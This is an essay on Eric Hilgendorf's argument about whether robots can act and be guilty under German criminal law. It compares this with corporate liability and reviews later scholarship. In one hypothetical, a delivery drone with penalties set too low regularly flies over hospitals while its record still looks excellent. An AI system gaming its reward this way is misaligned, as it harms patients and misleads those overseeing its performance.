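# Eric Hilgendorf on whether robots can be guilty under criminal law

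## Action, guilt and the punishment of companies in German law

"Können Roboter schuldhaft handeln?" ("Can robots act culpably?") is a 2012 book chapter by the German criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf on whether basic normative terms of the law, such as action and guilt, can be applied to machines. In German criminal law, guilt (*Schuld*) means the personal blameworthiness of an offender for a wrongful act, and no court may punish without it. A robot that injures someone, however severely, therefore raises the question of whether a robot can be blamed at all. German lawyers had already debated a similar question about companies for decades, and Hilgendorf draws on that debate.

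Hilgendorf has doctorates in philosophy, on argumentation in jurisprudence, and in law, on the criminal liability of producers in the "risk society", according to his official University of Würzburg profile, *Leiter der Forschungsstelle*. He has held a chair of criminal law and legal theory at Würzburg since 2001. In 2010 he founded a research centre on robot law there, which he still directs. The university says the centre works on driverless vehicles, collaborative robots and artificially intelligent software.

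### How German courts test for a crime

German judges examine a suspected crime in a fixed order. They ask whether the conduct matches a statute's definition of an offence (*Tatbestand*), then whether it was wrongful, and last whether the person acted with guilt. Suppose a woman deliberately smashes the window of a stranger's car. Her conduct fits the definition of criminal damage. If she did it to free a small child from the heat, necessity justifies the damage, so her conduct was not wrongful and the examination ends. If there was no child and she did it because she disliked the driver, she acted wrongfully. But if a severe delusion kept her from seeing that she was doing wrong, she acted without guilt and a court cannot punish her. A court cannot punish a boy of thirteen either, because under the Criminal Code children under fourteen are incapable of guilt.

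Under section 63 of the Criminal Code, a court can send a dangerous offender to a psychiatric hospital even if it finds no guilt. German lawyers call such an order a measure (*Maßregel*) and distinguish it from a punishment because it protects the public without assigning blame.

Action (*Handlung*) must be established first, because criminal law deals only with conduct that counts as a person's own. If a passer-by shoves the woman and her elbow goes through the glass, she has not acted, so questions of necessity or delusion do not arise. Uncontrollable reflexes are the other standard case of non-action, as Gleß and Weigend note in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* ("Intelligent Agents and Criminal Law", 2014).

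German scholars debated what else an action requires mainly in the middle of the twentieth century. On the causal theory, any willed movement of the body is an action, which excludes little more than reflexes and movements caused by a shove. The social theory adds that the movement must have some bearing on social life. The purposive theory, which the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel championed, is much more demanding than the causal theory. It requires conduct that a person's will directs towards a goal. Gleß and Weigend argue that to set goals in this sense, an agent would at least have to understand what it is doing and know that its conduct can affect other people.

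They conclude that whether something can act depends on how action is defined, and that the more self-aware goal-setting the definition requires, the fewer non-humans qualify. They were writing about machines, but the conclusion also applies to companies. A company has no body to move, and whether it has a will depends on whether a board resolution counts as an act of will.

### What guilt means

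The classic German statement of what guilt is comes from a 1952 decision of the Federal Court of Justice (*Bundesgerichtshof*), the country's highest criminal court. A lawyer had pressed a client for his fee by threatening to drop her defence, believing that he was entitled to do so. The judges had to decide whether a person who does not know that he is doing wrong can be guilty. They wrote that human beings are disposed to "free, responsible, moral self-determination", and that a morally mature person can therefore decide for the law and against wrong, adjust his conduct to legal norms and avoid what the law forbids. The reproach of guilt is that the offender decided for wrong although he was able to decide for the law.

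The guilt principle (*Schuldgrundsatz*), which forbids the state to punish anyone without guilt, has constitutional rank in Germany. The Federal Constitutional Court bases it on human dignity and, in its 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, counted it among the parts of the constitution that no amendment can remove. According to Gleß and Weigend, the principle requires in each case that the offender could have avoided the deed with an effort that one could reasonably expect of them. A parliament that wanted to punish something incapable of guilt would therefore face a constitutional problem as well as a philosophical one.

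The 1952 formula is weak because it relies on free will. No court can establish that a defendant could have decided otherwise at the time, and brain researchers have revived the old doubt whether anyone ever can. Tatjana Hörnle, a German criminal law scholar, thinks the reproach unfair for this reason. She would drop the language of guilt and blame offenders only for having done something unlawful. Her proposal appears in a 2024 essay collection on the guilt principle, which Schiemann (2025) reviewed in *Wolfgang Wohlers/Kurt Seelmann (Hrsg.): Schuldgrundsatz*. Schiemann has doubts about the proposal because, if offenders are blamed only for unlawful conduct, it is hard to see what justifies something as grave as a prison sentence.

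Most criminal lawyers have kept the word "guilt" but reconsidered what a judge does in using it. According to the usual history, lawyers first understood guilt psychologically, as the offender's mental relation to the deed, and later normatively, as a reproach that others make. Montenegro and Renzikowski, two contributors to the same collection, dispute that the psychological concept ever prevailed. Even if they are right, the distinction is useful here because people often reproach companies, although a company has no psyche.

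The functional concept of guilt, whose best-known defender is Günther Jakobs, goes further in the same direction. On this view, judges attribute guilt because doing so upholds trust in legal norms, and they need not prove free will. A crime is a social conflict, and the guilty party is whoever counts as responsible for it. Freedom, too, is something people ascribe to one another, because their society needs them to recognise each other as free. Gleß and Weigend take this approach seriously but warn that attributing guilt arbitrarily would undermine the social function of criminal law. As a minimum, they require that the guilty party be able to judge its own past decisions by an ethical standard.

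Schiemann reports that the contributors disagree sharply over the functional concept of guilt. Stuckenberg finds that functional theories explain more than theories that treat guilt as something that already exists in the world. Frisch warns against letting society's need for deterrence and reassurance determine guilt. Greco insists that guilt must be more than an attributable breach of a norm, since it is why an offender has no right to complain about being punished. Greco's demand is hard for a functionalist to meet, because guilt is supposed to limit what the state may do to a person for the common good, and it is not obvious how it can do so if who is guilty also depends on the common good.

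### Fines without a conviction

Unlike almost every other member state of the European Union, Germany has no general criminal law for companies. The law firm Skadden's briefing *Germany Set To Quadruple Maximum Corporate Fines And Codify Statutory Sentencing Criteria* (2026) attributes this to the doctrine of guilt. Guilt requires the ability to recognise that one's conduct is wrong and to act on that insight. A legal person lacks this ability, so it cannot be guilty or commit a crime.

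The authorities can still fine a company under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (*Gesetz über Ordnungswidrigkeiten*) when a member of its management has committed a crime or a regulatory offence, either in the company's interest or in breach of the company's duties. For example, if a managing director bribes an official to win a contract, the company can be fined in addition to the director's criminal trial. When a more junior employee commits the offence, prosecutors can often rely on a manager's failure to supervise, which is itself a regulatory offence.

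When Skadden's briefing appeared in May 2026, German law capped the punitive part of such a fine at €10 million for an intentional crime and €5 million for a negligent one. The very large German sanctions against companies came mostly from the forfeiture of unlawful gains, which has no upper limit. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig imposed €1 billion on Volkswagen over its manipulated diesel engines, of which €5 million was the fine and €995 million was forfeited economic benefit. In the 2008 bribery case against Siemens, the fine was €250,000 out of €395 million.

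These proportions matter for the theory because only the fine looks like punishment. Taking back a profit blames nobody, since nobody has a right to the proceeds of a crime. Skadden describe the fine as the element that actually expresses censure of the company. The traditional answer is that a regulatory fine is a reminder of duty and lacks the moral condemnation of a criminal conviction. The drafters of the Act marked this difference by requiring "reproachable" (*vorwerfbar*) conduct for a regulatory offence, where criminal lawyers would speak of guilt. The difference in wording may mean little, however, since the Federal Court of Justice explained guilt itself as a reproach.

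### Two objections to punishing companies

The two classic objections to corporate criminal liability are that a company cannot act and that it cannot be guilty. Gleß and Weigend see the same two obstacles to criminal liability for robots.

The objection about action is the easier one to answer. Opponents of corporate liability argue that a company cannot make a willed bodily movement, and that whatever a company "does", some human being does. Defenders reply that the law already attributes the acts of a company's organs, such as its board, to the company. Civil courts do this daily when they hold a firm to a contract that its director signed, and section 30 relies on the same attribution. An opponent can insist that attribution only shifts the consequences of the director's act, and that criminal law requires an act by the company itself. But criminal law has never been limited to bodily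 movement. A father who lets his infant starve may be guilty of homicide although he did nothing, and German lawyers had to stretch the causal theory to cover such omissions. Since they have already extended the concept of action in this way, they need a better reason to exclude companies than the lack of a body.

Guilt is harder to establish for a company than action. The simplest reply is to attribute the manager's guilt to the company, as with the manager's act. But guilt is personal, and the guilt principle forbids punishing one human being for the guilt of another. Treating companies differently would need an argument.

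A more promising reply is that a badly organised company is itself at fault. Swiss law takes this approach. Under article 102, paragraph 2, of the Swiss Criminal Code, a court can punish a company for certain offences, including bribery and money laundering, whether or not any individual is punishable, if the company failed to take all reasonable organisational precautions against them. The fault lies in the company's controls and lines of reporting, which may have developed over decades under many managers, so it is plausible to attribute it to the company rather than to any single person in it. Someone who applies the 1952 formula strictly will still object that a defective reporting line is not a moral decision.

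Others revise the concept of guilt itself. Aichele, whose essay Schiemann summarises in the same review, holds that guilt is only the result of a completed judgement of attribution. It does not exist before the judgement, which, he notes, agrees well with the presumption of innocence. Because the procedure of attribution is formal, it could also result in the guilt of a legal person. The functional concept of guilt could include companies too, provided that the public really does treat them as responsible authors of what happens in their name. Both replies show that *a* concept of guilt can include companies, but not that a company has the moral self-determination the judges described in 1952. A critic who thinks guilt means such self-determination will say that the replies use a different concept.

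Another reply draws on the constitution. If the guilt principle protects human dignity, it does not protect companies, which have none, and Parliament might then be free to sanction them on other terms. But the sanction then begins to look like a measure, which controls a danger without blaming anybody. Lehmkuhl, writing on Swiss law in the collection, rejects calling company penalties "measures". In her view, the label disguises sanctions that plainly condemn and deter, and the legislature must still state when a company is responsible. Her criticism applies with some force to the German regulatory fine as well, which is not called a punishment but serves some of the same purposes.

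### Failed drafts and the bill of 2026

Several attempts to settle the matter by statute have failed. In 2013 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia drafted a criminal code for associations, including companies (*Verbandsstrafgesetzbuch*), and brought it to that autumn's conference of German justice ministers. Angela Merkel's last government (2018–2021) prepared a Corporate Sanctions Act (*Verbandssanktionengesetz*), whose title avoided the word punishment. Transparency International Deutschland has continued to call for such a statute, and its entry in the parliamentary lobby register, *Unternehmensstrafrecht bzw. Verbandssanktionenrecht einführen* (2024), was still current in June 2026.

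In 2026 the government took a smaller step, in a bill on environmental crime. The bill, published as the Bundestag's *Drucksache 21/6133* (2026), would implement a European directive that member states had to put into national law by 21 May of that year. It would also rewrite section 30, and the law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Tighter environmental laws increase general business risks* points out that the new version would cover all companies and all offences. The maximum fine would rise fourfold, to €40 million for intentional crimes and €20 million for negligent ones. The cabinet adopted the bill on 29 April, and the Bundestag scheduled its first debate for 11 June, according to Hausding's *Richtlinie zum strafrechtlichen Schutz der Umwelt* (2026). A committee hearing followed in July. That month, Petzsche and Bohn's *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht* (2026) still described the bill as going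 through parliament.

Skadden call the result a "corporate criminal law light", although a company would still formally pay a regulatory fine and have no criminal conviction. New rules for setting the fine would require prosecutors and judges to weigh the significance of the offence, the company's economic circumstances and "the reproach attaching to the company". They would also have to consider what the company had done, before and after the offence, to prevent and uncover wrongdoing. A Swiss court examines much the same facts when it decides whether a company organised itself badly enough to deserve punishment. In the German bill these facts affect only the size of the fine, and liability still depends on an offence by a member of the management.

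## Hilgendorf's argument for carrying legal words over to machines

Hilgendorf published his chapter in *Jenseits von Mensch und Maschine* ("Beyond Human and Machine"), a volume that Susanne Beck edited. According to its subtitle, the chapter is about whether "our basic normative vocabulary" can be transferred to machines. Ibold (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* ("Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law"), reports its argument with page references and then rejects it. On her account, Hilgendorf decides whether a machine can act by looking for something in it that corresponds to the human will, but when he turns to guilt, he asks whether people would have any practical use for treating the machine as free.

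An example Hilgendorf gave the same year illustrates his argument. A care robot watching over a patient mistakes serious breathing trouble for snoring and does not call the doctor, and the patient has a stroke. Hilgendorf described the case to the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, and The Local's *Do robot lawyers dream of electric briefs?* retold it in English. He was concerned there with who would pay. For a criminal lawyer, the case also raises the questions of whether the robot acted at all and whether anyone could blame it.

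### A program in place of a will

The main obstacle to calling a robot's conduct an action is the requirement of a will. Supporters of the social theory usually define an action as socially significant conduct that is or could be controlled by a human will. A robot's failure to call a doctor is certainly significant, so whether it is an action depends on whether the robot has anything that could count as a will.

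Hilgendorf proposes the program as the machine's counterpart to the human will (pp. 125–127 of the chapter). He argues that people mostly follow rules, since otherwise nobody could predict what they will do. A program also consists of rules, of the form "if this happens, do that". He therefore thinks it justified to "venture the analogy" that a program controls a machine as the will controls a person. He admits that the analogy is reductionist and leaves out most of the complexity of human willing, but he considers it legitimate as long as nobody has settled whether the human brain does more than follow rules. A machine's behaviour would then fail to count as an action only in cases such as irresistible external force. The care robot would therefore have acted, or culpably or otherwise failed to act, in its own right.

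Ibold objects that this argument is far too broad, because all technology turns an input into an output according to some rule. If following rules were enough for action, a light switch would act when the lamp goes on, a car would act when it runs over a pedestrian, and a gun would act when it kills. Whether a machine is intelligent would make no difference. She adds that Hilgendorf's account is close to the causal theory of action but requires even less, because causal theorists also require some connection with a will.

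Hilgendorf has a partial answer in the case of the gun. The finger on the trigger is an external force that the gun cannot resist, like a passer-by's shove. This answer does not cover a thermostat or an ordinary factory robot, which run for hours without anyone touching them. The underlying problem is that "following a rule" has two meanings. A driver who stops at a red light knows the rule and could break it, while a thermostat's behaviour merely fits a rule, as the path of a falling stone does. Hilgendorf's remark that people are predictable because they keep to rules uses the first meaning, but programs, at least simple ones, follow rules only in the second sense.

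Scientists do not know whether the human brain is only following rules when a person wills something, so the analogy between humans and machines is only a possibility. This means nobody can rule out that a machine has something like a will, but it is not enough to show that robots act.

A narrower version of the argument would avoid the problem of the talking light switch. Gleß and Weigend consider what follows from the causal theory. According to Ibold, they distinguish vacuum cleaners and conventional cars, which people use as physical objects, from agents whose ability to learn takes them out of constant human control. They think such agents can make "willed" decisions in the causal sense. Hilgendorf could adopt this distinction, but he would then have to say that independence from human control, rather than a program's rules, corresponds to the will.

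### Free will as a useful fiction

Guilt seems harder to transfer to machines, because the Federal Court of Justice explained it in 1952 in terms of human dispositions. Hilgendorf also reads the decision as linking guilt to being human (p. 129). He gets around this by treating free will as something that people ascribe (pp. 130–131). They could also ascribe it to robots, as a fiction, if a practical need arose.

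Hilgendorf currently sees no such need, since an engineer can reprogram a robot to change its behaviour. After the patient's stroke, a technician would adjust how the care robot classifies breathing sounds, and reproaching the robot would add nothing. He makes an exception for systems that cannot sensibly be reprogrammed, for example because they teach themselves. He writes that one could conceivably inflict some harm on such a machine (*Übelszufügung*) so that it changes its behaviour, but adds that nobody need call this punishment.

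Hilgendorf thus considered robot guilt conceivable but unnecessary for the machines of 2012, and he did not recommend introducing it. In the interview he said that putting a robot on trial was still "pure science fiction" and that no new criminal law was needed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had proposed a criminal law for robots in 2008, arguing that robots would at some point answer for their own actions, like a teenager who leaves home. Hilgendorf did not want to discuss this at the congress on robot law he was organising in Bielefeld in May 2012. For cases like that of the care robot, he had considered compulsory liability insurance, if insurers were willing to offer it.

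Ibold classes Hilgendorf's account of guilt as functional because it starts from a practical need, although she notes that he does not call it that himself. Jakobs's version is concerned with the public's trust in norms, whereas the need Hilgendorf describes is to change a machine's future behaviour. Whether guilt is useful for that purpose is largely an engineering question, and his argument is vulnerable on this point.

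Ibold points out that self-learning systems already exist, which might seem to meet the condition that Hilgendorf placed in the future. But she says developers still have a good deal of control over these systems, though users have lost some. Engineers can take a system offline and retrain it, even if it keeps learning while in use.

Modern training methods make the exception look even weaker. Engineers often train a system by giving it a numerical reward for good results and a penalty for bad ones. The penalty changes later behaviour by altering the numbers inside the system that determine its output, so it is a kind of reprogramming, though it may seem to be the harm Hilgendorf had in mind. He needs a case in which harming a machine changes its behaviour and reprogramming it does not. That would require a machine that minds what happens to it and connects this with what it did. No one can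 rule out such a machine, but the ability to learn does not by itself produce one.

His remark that the harm need not be called punishment also weakens his argument. If the only purpose of harming a robot is to make it safer, a court could order a measure like those it already orders without finding guilt, and the law would have no reason to pretend that the robot has free will. That fiction is needed only if someone wants to blame the robot, and wanting to correct its behaviour does not explain why anyone should blame it.

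### The comparison with companies

The debate over companies seems to offer a way past these difficulties, since a company has no mind of its own either. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, counts the comparison among the recurring arguments for punishing robots. Its first part is simple:

1. Some legal systems hold companies guilty of crimes, and they are right to do so.
2. A company is not a human being.
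3. Therefore, something can be guilty without being a human being.

The conclusion follows, and it is useful against anyone who thinks that the word "guilt" applies only to humans by definition. But a robot can be guilty only if it also meets every other requirement for guilt, and the fact that a company can be guilty doesn't show that a robot meets them.

Hilgendorf's German opponents do not accept that legal systems are right to hold companies guilty, and German law itself does not convict companies, for the reasons given above. The criminal lawyer Luís Greco considers guilt so personal that neither a company nor a machine can have it. Ibold reports his view that guilt without this personal element would be guilt in name only. Greco accepts the comparison between companies and robots but draws the opposite conclusion, because whatever disqualifies the company disqualifies the robot too.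 The fact that many countries convict companies will not persuade him. Weigend, who is more open to corporate liability, thinks it rests more on pragmatism about preventing crime than on consistent theory. A legislature may have good practical reasons to convict companies, so its decision to do so does not show that companies can be guilty.

But if companies can be guilty, it matters whether their guilt comes from their managers or from bad organisation. Attributing a manager's guilt to the company is no help with the care robot, because it requires a guilty human, and the courts can simply convict that person. Organisational fault is more promising. One might say that the robot's training disposed it to ignore a gasping patient, much as bad reporting lines dispose a firm to ignore warnings. Navarro Cardoso (2026), in *Anotaciones sobre la responsabilidad penal de las "personas artificiales"*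 ("Notes on the Criminal Liability of 'Artificial Persons'"), finds that certain theories of corporate liability would support the criminal liability of an artificial system, "at least in appearance".

The qualification is fair. A badly organised company could have taken precautions that it didn't take, because it has directors who understand warnings and can order changes. Even if no single person in the company is to blame, there are always people in it who can understand a demand to organise it better. A robot's training, however, is arranged by its developers, who are not part of the robot.

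The most serious difference between the two cases is that companies, according to Weigend, can make free decisions through their statutory organs, while today's robots cannot make free decisions. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, likewise emphasises that companies are aggregations of human beings. If he is right, the comparison shows less than it first seemed to, because even if a guilty party need not be a human being, it may still have to be made up of human beings.

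Punishment also works differently for companies and robots. Weigend explains that when a car maker sells defective cars and investigators cannot find the responsible engineer, holding the company liable gives it a strong incentive to select, train and supervise its staff properly. Managers react to the prospect of a fine, and the company can compensate the victims, while a robot that owns nothing can do neither. Chesterman gives the example of a driverless car with legal personality, whose manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages itself. He fears that engineers would build autonomy into their systems and then deny having control over them.

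Ownership is the easiest of these gaps to close. A statute could require a fund for each robot, or the compulsory insurance that Hilgendorf considered, so that the patient's family would receive compensation. But the manufacturer or the hospital would pay the premium, and nobody would feel blamed by a penalty that an insurer paid on a machine's behalf. As Ibold notes, civil lawyers discuss robot personality to fill gaps in compensation. Because guilt in criminal law is personal, convicting a robot would not make it easier to prosecute its producer.

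The ability to answer a charge does not decisively separate companies from robots either. A company appears in court through its lawyers and directors, and a court could appoint someone to speak for a robot. Gleß and Weigend mention a cock that was tried in Basel in 1474, accused of having laid an egg from which a basilisk would hatch, and put to death. European courts of that period sometimes appointed defence counsel for accused animals. A chatbot could even respond to the accusation in its own words, which neither the cock nor a company can do. The difficulty is whether anyone on the defendant's side understands the reproach. A company's directors understand it, whereas only the cock's counsel did, and a robot's fluent reply does not show whether the robot understands.

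Hilgendorf could answer that all these differences concern what companies and robots are like, whereas his argument about guilt depends on what people need. On that view, the company is a precedent because lawmakers once found it useful to treat an artificial entity as responsible, and they may find it useful again. This is the best use of the comparison, but it requires showing that holding robots responsible would be useful. Weigend disputes this, arguing that a fine changes how a company behaves because people inside it respond, and that nothing comparable happens inside a robot. He accepts that later machines might be sensitive to moral blame, but concludes that the corporate precedent does not make the idea of guilt plausible enough for today's robots.

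Ying Hu's law-review article *Robot Criminals* (2019) makes the comparison more fully in English. Hu would extend criminal liability only to robots that can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate their reasons. This test is much stricter than Hilgendorf's, which requires a program that corresponds to a will. Chesterman cites the article among proposals for trying robots and "punishing" them by reprogramming or, in extreme cases, destruction. Hilgendorf, by contrast, thinks that because robots can be reprogrammed, nobody needs to punish them. The two positions are compatible only if a conviction achieves something that a software update does not, such as a public statement that the victim was wronged.

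### Hilgendorf's later work

Hilgendorf did not think the chapter had settled the matter. Two years later he edited *Robotik im Kontext von Recht und Moral* (2014) ("Robotics in the Context of Law and Morality"), which the publisher advertised by asking whether existing legal and moral concepts apply to interaction between humans and machines.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", a legal status under which they would be responsible for damage they cause. Hilgendorf was a member of the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which urged policymakers in its June 2019 *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* not to create legal personality for AI systems or robots. The group considered such a status inconsistent with human responsibility and warned of moral hazard,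 meaning that people take less care when something else will bear the consequences. The Commission left electronic persons out of its 2021 proposal for an AI Act.

The group had some fifty members, so its advice is limited evidence of what any one of them thinks. Even if Hilgendorf agreed with all of it, he would not have had to retract the chapter. The group was advising on what the law should do, whereas in 2012 he had asked whether legal concepts could be extended to machines. Someone can believe that a robot could be guilty in principle and still think that no parliament should make it so. Hilgendorf had also told the press in 2012 that no new criminal law was needed.

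Hilgendorf's emphasis has changed, though it is less clear whether his view has. *Digitalização e Direito* (2020) ("Digitalisation and Law"), a collection of his essays in Portuguese translation, includes one on self-learning systems in networked factories whose title refers to the "diffusion of responsibility". Its scenarios include an attack on such a factory, residual risks that a manufacturer cannot avoid, and the liability of collectives. In an essay on automated driving, he asks whether the principle of trust, which normally allows a careful driver to rely on other road users to obey the rules, should extend to machines. Extending it would affect whether a human driver was negligent in relying on a machine, which a court could decide without ruling on whether the machine was guilty.

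## The German dispute over whether a machine can be guilty

Hilgendorf concluded in 2012 that robot guilt was conceivable but unnecessary. German-speaking criminal lawyers have since argued over what would have to be true before a court could find a machine guilty. Most who have written books on the subject think no court ever should. In *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review named after the author it criticises, Spilgies (2026) lists six monographs since 2021, including Ibold's, that reject criminal responsibility for AI itself, both under present law and as a reform. Two books from 2025, by Möllenbeck and by Quarck, take the other side.

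### The drone that flies over hospitals

In 2014, when criminal lawyers had barely begun to discuss the subject, Sabine Gleß, who teaches in Basel, and Thomas Weigend of Cologne argued that neither a learning robot nor a search engine can be guilty. They accept that a learning robot may act under the thin causal definition of action. A search engine is a harder case because it has no body, so lawyers would have to remove most of the bodily element from the concept of action to include it.

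Their reason comes from a tradition they trace to Locke and Kant, in which a person is a being that can think about itself. Someone who is conscious of her freedom inevitably sees her deeds as her own, which entitles others to hold her responsible. A robot may learn and make decisions nobody predicted, but it is not aware of being free and does not see itself as having rights and duties.

This is why they set a minimum even for guilt that is only attributed. Reproaching someone begins an ethical dialogue, and a being that cannot have a good or bad conscience cannot answer. The state can only protect people from such a being, as it does from a wild animal or a person with severe delusions.

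They test this on a delivery drone. Its operator wants it to deliver a parcel before 5 p.m. while respecting noise limits and people's privacy. The programmers therefore give it detailed rules, such as not flying low over hospitals or penthouse flats. The drone earns bonus points for keeping a rule and penalty points for breaking one, with more penalty points for more serious breaches. If it collects a heavy penalty for flying over two hospitals to save time, on the next trip it chooses a slightly longer route that spares the patients the noise.

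Gleß and Weigend think one could certainly call the drone guilty of the first flight. They argue that doing so would help to settle the conflict between fast delivery and the patients' rest only if a complex points system does for the drone what ethical self-assessment does for a human being. Anyone who accepts this equivalence must also relax the requirement that a guilty agent understand that its conduct is wrong. It would be enough for the agent to recognise the conduct as undesirable and rate it negatively for that reason.

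They add that this relaxed standard would have to apply to human agents too, which makes it hard to accept. A man who knows only that other people disapprove of theft, and who weighs their disapproval against what he would gain, would meet it. A points system also gives the drone no way to object to the penalties themselves, as a person with a conscience could. If the programmers set the hospital penalty too low, the drone will regularly fly over hospitals and its record will still look excellent.

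Gleß and Weigend expressly tied their refusal to the technology of their time, and some of their description is now out of date. They wrote that a search engine forbidden to complete a certain woman's name with "prostitution" would not readily infer that "call girl" was also forbidden. Language models now draw such inferences routinely. They can also criticise their own earlier answers using a code of ethics that someone gives them. Whether a model is then judging itself, or only writing what a self-critical person would write, is a hard question. But if Gleß and Weigend require only functional equivalence, it is no longer enough to reply that the technology is in its infancy.

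They also doubt that anyone can punish a robot. Somebody else would have to pay its fine, and they point out that destroying or completely reprogramming it only looks like a death penalty from the outside, because a robot has no will to live and is not affected as a human being would be. Human observers may see the destruction as censure, but the robot does not understand it that way. To be punishable, a machine would have to connect what happens to it with moral disapproval of what it did, and in 2014 they thought that was a long way off. Gless, Silverman and Weigend repeated both objections for English-speaking readers in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*

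### Guilt by attribution

Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, two criminal lawyers from St. Gallen in Switzerland, think those who take this approach look for guilt in the wrong place. Their paper *Guilty Robots?* (2018) deals with offences that nobody can trace to a single programming step, for example when a trading algorithm learns by itself to break market rules. They compare this with human conduct, where nobody can trace all the causes of an act either, but people still treat the act as the person's own.

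Simmler and Markwalder see free will as part of social reality and think biology has little to do with it. Hilgendorf called it a fiction that people could extend to robots. Simmler and Markwalder think "fiction" is the wrong word, because the belief in freedom shapes how people deal with one another, much as money is real because people accept it. They agree with Hilgendorf that "guilt" has no fixed meaning, but they do not think the main problem is one of language. In their view, robots cannot be guilty until society changes, even if a legal scholar redefines the word.

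They describe the necessary change using the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between cognitive and normative expectations. People revise a cognitive expectation when it is disappointed. If a vending machine keeps swallowing coins, for example, they stop expecting it to work and no longer use it. People hold on to a normative expectation even when someone violates it. If a shopkeeper keeps a customer's change, the customer insists that he had no right to do so and still expects shopkeepers to be honest. On the functional concept of guilt, criminal law exists to maintain normative expectations after such violations. A robot could therefore be guilty once people treated it like the shopkeeper, so that its offence called the norm into question and only punishment could restore confidence in the norm.

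Simmler and Markwalder insist that this attribution is not arbitrary, and that a legislature could not bring it about by declaring robots electronic persons. Such a status could at most follow once people already treated robots as persons. They think society has not reached that point, but they see early signs in the way engineers speak of a robot's "actions" and "thinking", and in a British experiment in which people were anxious not to hurt a humanoid robot's feelings.

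They argue, against Gleß and Weigend, that consciousness and self-reflection are themselves qualities that people attribute to one another. They also reject the requirement that the offender must feel the punishment. In their view, punishment works mainly as a symbol, and its deterrent effect on individual offenders is so controversial that the courts could hardly operate if guilt depended on it.

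Weigend calls this probably the most sophisticated argument so far for robots' criminal responsibility, and concedes that he can hardly disprove a prediction about the future. But he doubts that "criminal sanctions" would still be the right term for what such a society did to its robots, since the term relies on censure, moral blame and retribution.

A more basic difficulty for a strict attribution theory is that blame seems to be a judgment about some fact about the person blamed, even if judges have only rough ways of finding it. If a driver who ran down a cyclist turns out to have had an unforeseeable seizure, people withdraw the blame and think they were mistaken. They do not think that the driver was guilty until they changed their minds. The Basel cock of 1474 raises the same problem. Historians disagree about whether animal trials expressed retribution or a wish for protection against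 the devil's work. But if the citizens of Basel sincerely blamed the cock, the theory implies that it was guilty in Basel in 1474. Simmler and Markwalder could accept this, and add that withdrawing blame after a seizure is another rule of the practice, but many readers will find that position hard to accept.

Simmler has since written a book on criminal responsibility when humans and machines work together, *Strafrechtliche Verantwortung beim Zusammenwirken von Mensch und Maschine* (2025). Spilgies counts it among the six that reject the criminal responsibility of AI. This fits the article's conclusion about present-day robots. But the article called a guilty robot neither unrealistic nor unlikely in the future, so a rejection that extends to future legislation is more cautious.

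Tatjana Hörnle, who would drop the language of guilt for human offenders too, is similarly open to robot liability after asking what trials are for. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law*, Hörnle (2024) considers it "at best a weak argument" against robot liability that it would break with the tradition of personal guilt, because criminal law has changed before. She doubts that deterrence would work on robots, which are not tempted by greed or carried away by emotion. But through its verdict, a court also tells victims that someone wronged them and that they did not merely have bad luck. She thinks it might be enough for this purpose that a robot understands what others consider wrong and why, can explain its choices and adapts its conduct. The court would blame the robot without making it suffer. Hörnle leaves open whether the public would regard such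 a trial as a travesty.

### A criminal law for machines

Möllenbeck's *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Machine Criminal Law", 2025) goes further and argues for creating such a law. According to Schiemann (2026), who reviewed the book, Möllenbeck sees good reasons to equate what an AI system does with human action, and finds it at least arguable that a sufficiently complex system could think as humans do. Schiemann finds Möllenbeck's treatment of free will very cursory. This is a serious gap in a proposal like this, because the traditional objection concerns guilt far more than action.

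Lasse Ferdinand Quarck puts much more effort into the question of guilt in *Die künstliche Intelligenz in der Strafrechtsdogmatik* ("Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law Doctrine", 2025), a prize-winning doctoral thesis from Kiel. Spilgies's review is hostile throughout, but it sets out the argument in detail. Quarck begins with cases in which an AI system does harm although its makers and users were careful, so no human is punishable. He thinks the law cannot accept this, because people would lose trust in its norms if the harm went unpunished. He therefore wants to punish the AI system itself, but only if it is "strong" AI, with abilities equal to a human being's. He expects such AI to be some decades away. A panel of experts from several disciplines would decide when a system had reached that level. Parliament would then give such systems the status of electronic persons, either in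 the existing Criminal Code or in a separate code for AI.

Quarck also examines companies, and rejects the view that they can act or be guilty. He argues that guilt presupposes an individual who acts with moral freedom, even when guilt is something others attribute. He nevertheless borrows the idea of a "social actor" from the debate about companies and applies it to intelligent machines. He adds that punishing companies in Austria has not damaged the rest of criminal law there, and he expects that punishing AI would not damage it either.

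Quarck can avoid a flat contradiction by saying that a company has a social role but no mind of its own, whereas strong AI would have both. But then the comparison with companies shows only that a machine could have a social role, which was never the main obstacle to its being guilty. His argument depends on the machine having the kind of freedom that companies lack, and he assumes this rather than showing it. He concedes that a machine whose behaviour is demonstrably determined could not be guilty, and states in a footnote that his study treats autonomous robots as undetermined.

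Spilgies mainly objects that Quarck treats guilt, like intelligence and intention, sometimes as an inner fact and sometimes as an attribution. Quarck defends his method by comparing it with the way courts establish intent. A judge who hears that the defendant stabbed someone in the chest infers that he accepted the victim's death. But "attribute" can mean two things. The judge is inferring a hidden fact from outward signs, and may be wrong. A legislature that makes eighteen the age of majority is creating a status, so nobody can object that some eighteen-year-olds are not "really" of age. Quarck switches between the two meanings. He says that a machine has a will if observers attribute one to it, yet he also requires real cognitive abilities, so that a machine that merely fools its users does not become a legal person.

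Spilgies concludes that only a purely factual or a purely social account is logically defensible. This goes too far, because many legal statuses combine a fact with a convention. The law sets the age of majority, for example, but a person's age is a fact. Gleß and Weigend also combine the two when they treat guilt as an attribution that requires the ability to judge oneself. Quarck's aim of requiring both is reasonable, but he does not say which abilities are needed or how anyone would establish them.

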